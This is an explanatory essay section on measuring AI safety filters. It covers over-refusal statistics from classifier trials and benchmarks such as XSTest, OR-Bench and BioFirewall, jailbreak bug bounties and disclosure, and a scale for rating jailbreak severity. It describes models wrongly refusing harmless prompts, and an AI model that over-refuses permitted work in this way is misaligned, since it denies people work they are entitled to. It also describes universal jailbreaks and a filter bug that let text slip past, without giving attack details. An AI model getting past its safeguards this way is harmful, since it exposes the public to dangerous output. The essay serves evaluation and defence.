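Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system blocked 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system checked in a trial run alongside the live service. The paper calls this the rate "on harmless queries", but it counts every blocked query, harmful or not. Since harmful queries are rare, the rate for harmless ones can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be much lower. If only 50 of the 500 queries blocked per million were harmless, for example, it would be about 0.005%.

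Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure compares a share of queries with a share of conversations, and the filters had different rules. Compared with the older design in the same paper, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems blocked even less. The blocking rate is partly a choice, because the researchers set the thresholds of several filters to block about 0.1% of conversations in WildChat.

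None of these figures is a false negative rate, because paid attackers' attempts are not a sample of harmful traffic. The counts are also small. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, attackers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but it could be partly luck. The questions and rewards also changed between campaigns, and the result doesn't carry over to Fable 5, which launched with a much wider safety margin.

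### Fixed tests

A fixed test uses the same questions for every model, so a developer can compare two versions before any user sees the new one. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 200 harmful ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 chosen to make several models refuse.

People often disagree with the labels in these tests. In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 people judge a random tenth of the prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench's hard set and other collections, along with answers from five small models. The participants considered about half of the OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless to be harmful. Nearly all objected to a prompt about expressing controversial opinions online without being detected, which either a dissident or a harasser could have written. They split evenly over one about making a convincing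 replica of a university degree as a prop. OR-Bench would count refusing either prompt as an error.

The participants spent an average of eight hours each, yet they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers of real traffic would have the same difficulty agreeing, so a developer should report how often its reviewers disagree along with any error rate.

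Three of the five models refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts they were given, so XSTest may be too easy to show differences between newer models. But the models were tested on only a tenth of XSTest, which included about 25 harmless prompts. A model that wrongly refused 5% of such prompts would have had more than a one in four chance of refusing none of those 25.

The score depends largely on which questions are asked. Llama-3.1 wrongly refused 17% of the XSTest sample and 13% of the OR-Bench sample, but 87% of a set that Zhang and colleagues wrote, in which harmless tasks such as counting words contained harmful phrases. None of these percentages is an estimate of how often Llama refuses ordinary users.

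Tests that use single questions can also miss faults that appear in longer conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with about 96% of harmless single prompts, but only a little over 60% of prompts in conversations built around a scenario, such as an ethics course or a magical world. The scenario prompts were harder because many would be harmful out of context, but real users also rely on context.

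*BioFirewall* (August 2026) covers more recent models on a narrow task. It reports how often three Claude models declined to engage with biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Declined harmless sequences | Declined toxins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |

Haiku would look perfect if it were tested only for over-refusal. Opus distinguished the two groups much better than Sonnet, though refusing to engage with a toxin does not prove that a model recognised it. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Sonnet and Opus, and models that do badly on biological sequences may do well on everyday questions.

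Other fixed tests measure how often a model gives answers it should have refused. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, the chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. A model could score a perfect 0% by refusing everything, as it could on any test that measures only harm.

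### Reports from experts

Experts deliberately try to cause failures, so they find ones that ordinary users rarely encounter. To test the filter that blocked 44% of traffic, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, and it estimates that 183 actively took part. They worked for an estimated 4,700 hours, submitted 113 reports and received $95,000 in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this is probably to be expected when a filter blocks so much traffic.

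Staff traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software bug. The system had continued to send a short stretch of text after the filter flagged the answer. Staff would probably never have found the bug through user complaints.

A single expert report can matter more than thousands of complaints. If 5,000 people report that a filter blocks debugging, staff learn how widespread the problem is, but most of the reports describe the same fault. An expert might report a jailbreak that works every time, which can spread to anyone who wants it. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 1,000 harmful requests, each from a different person, and 200 of those people learn the jailbreak. The filter would now miss all 200 of their requests and about eight of the other 800, roughly 20 times as many as before, but the number of complaints would hardly change.

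Expert reports can also lead a developer to overreact, as Anthropic arguably did when it tightened Fable 5's filter after the Amazon report.

A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of a system's security than it seems. Bounty participants found no attack that got full answers to every question from the two-filter system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites a co-author's research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The article argues that developers must give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks.

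In June 2026, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 and a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. OpenAI also has a safety bounty. Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic says they need its consent to publish even a jailbreak it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense while an attack still works, but after a fix it mainly stops outsiders from checking the repair and other developers from learning from it.

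Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 giving outside researchers a standard form for reporting flaws, and protection when they file a report. A standard form would make reports easier to compare and reproduce. Researchers need protection because testing a safeguard in good faith can look just like trying to misuse the model, and they may lose their accounts.

Expert testers miss problems too. Someone paid to extract weapons instructions has no reason to report a chatbot that encourages a lonely person to drop their friends. Even OpenAI's experienced testers sensed only that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. A few hundred specialists can't reproduce the languages, jobs and moods of millions of users, or the effects of talking to the same chatbot every night for three months.

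### A scale for jailbreaks

A developer with many expert reports has to decide which to handle first. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed scoring cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
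- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In Anthropic's later draft, staff add up the four scores to place the jailbreak at a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. They may raise the level afterwards but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

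This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it suits developers rather well. The more models there are with the same dangerous ability, the lower a jailbreak of any one of them scores. The Amazon report would presumably score low because weaker models could do the same things, which was Anthropic's own defence at the time. The scale also covers only harm that gets past the safeguards. There is no equivalent for rating wrongful blocks, such as a filter that costs an engineer a week's work.

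The industry has drafted a common scale but not yet adopted one. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had issued version 1.0 of a framework with four similar criteria. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December, and the draft is not yet meant to be relied on. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*, so a final version would have a good chance of being used.

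### Combining the sources

Suppose 300 programmers complain that a filter blocks routine database maintenance. To find out how common the fault is, staff could take a random sample of blocked database requests and ask experienced programmers which were harmless. Before loosening the filter, staff would also need to sample unblocked database requests to learn which harmful ones it already misses.

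Staff can then put the confirmed mistakes into a fixed test, paired with similar harmful requests. Once the retrained filter passes, experts should try to exploit the new exception, because malicious users may describe their work as database maintenance. After release, staff should sample the traffic again, since the fixed test contains only known mistakes.

The sources are particularly useful when their results differ. If complaints fall by half but the sampled rate of wrongful blocks stays the same, users have probably given up reporting or left. If complaints double while the sampled rate stays the same, the developer may have made its block notices clearer or gained more users. A filter that passes its fixed test but misses harmful requests in the sample needs a new test as well as more training.

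OpenAI's results conflicted in this way for GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about self-harm, which got worse in simulated conversations but not in a live trial. Clinicians could help to settle which result to believe by reading a random sample of real conversations about self-harm. This sample would contain far more of the relevant answers than a general sample of the same size.
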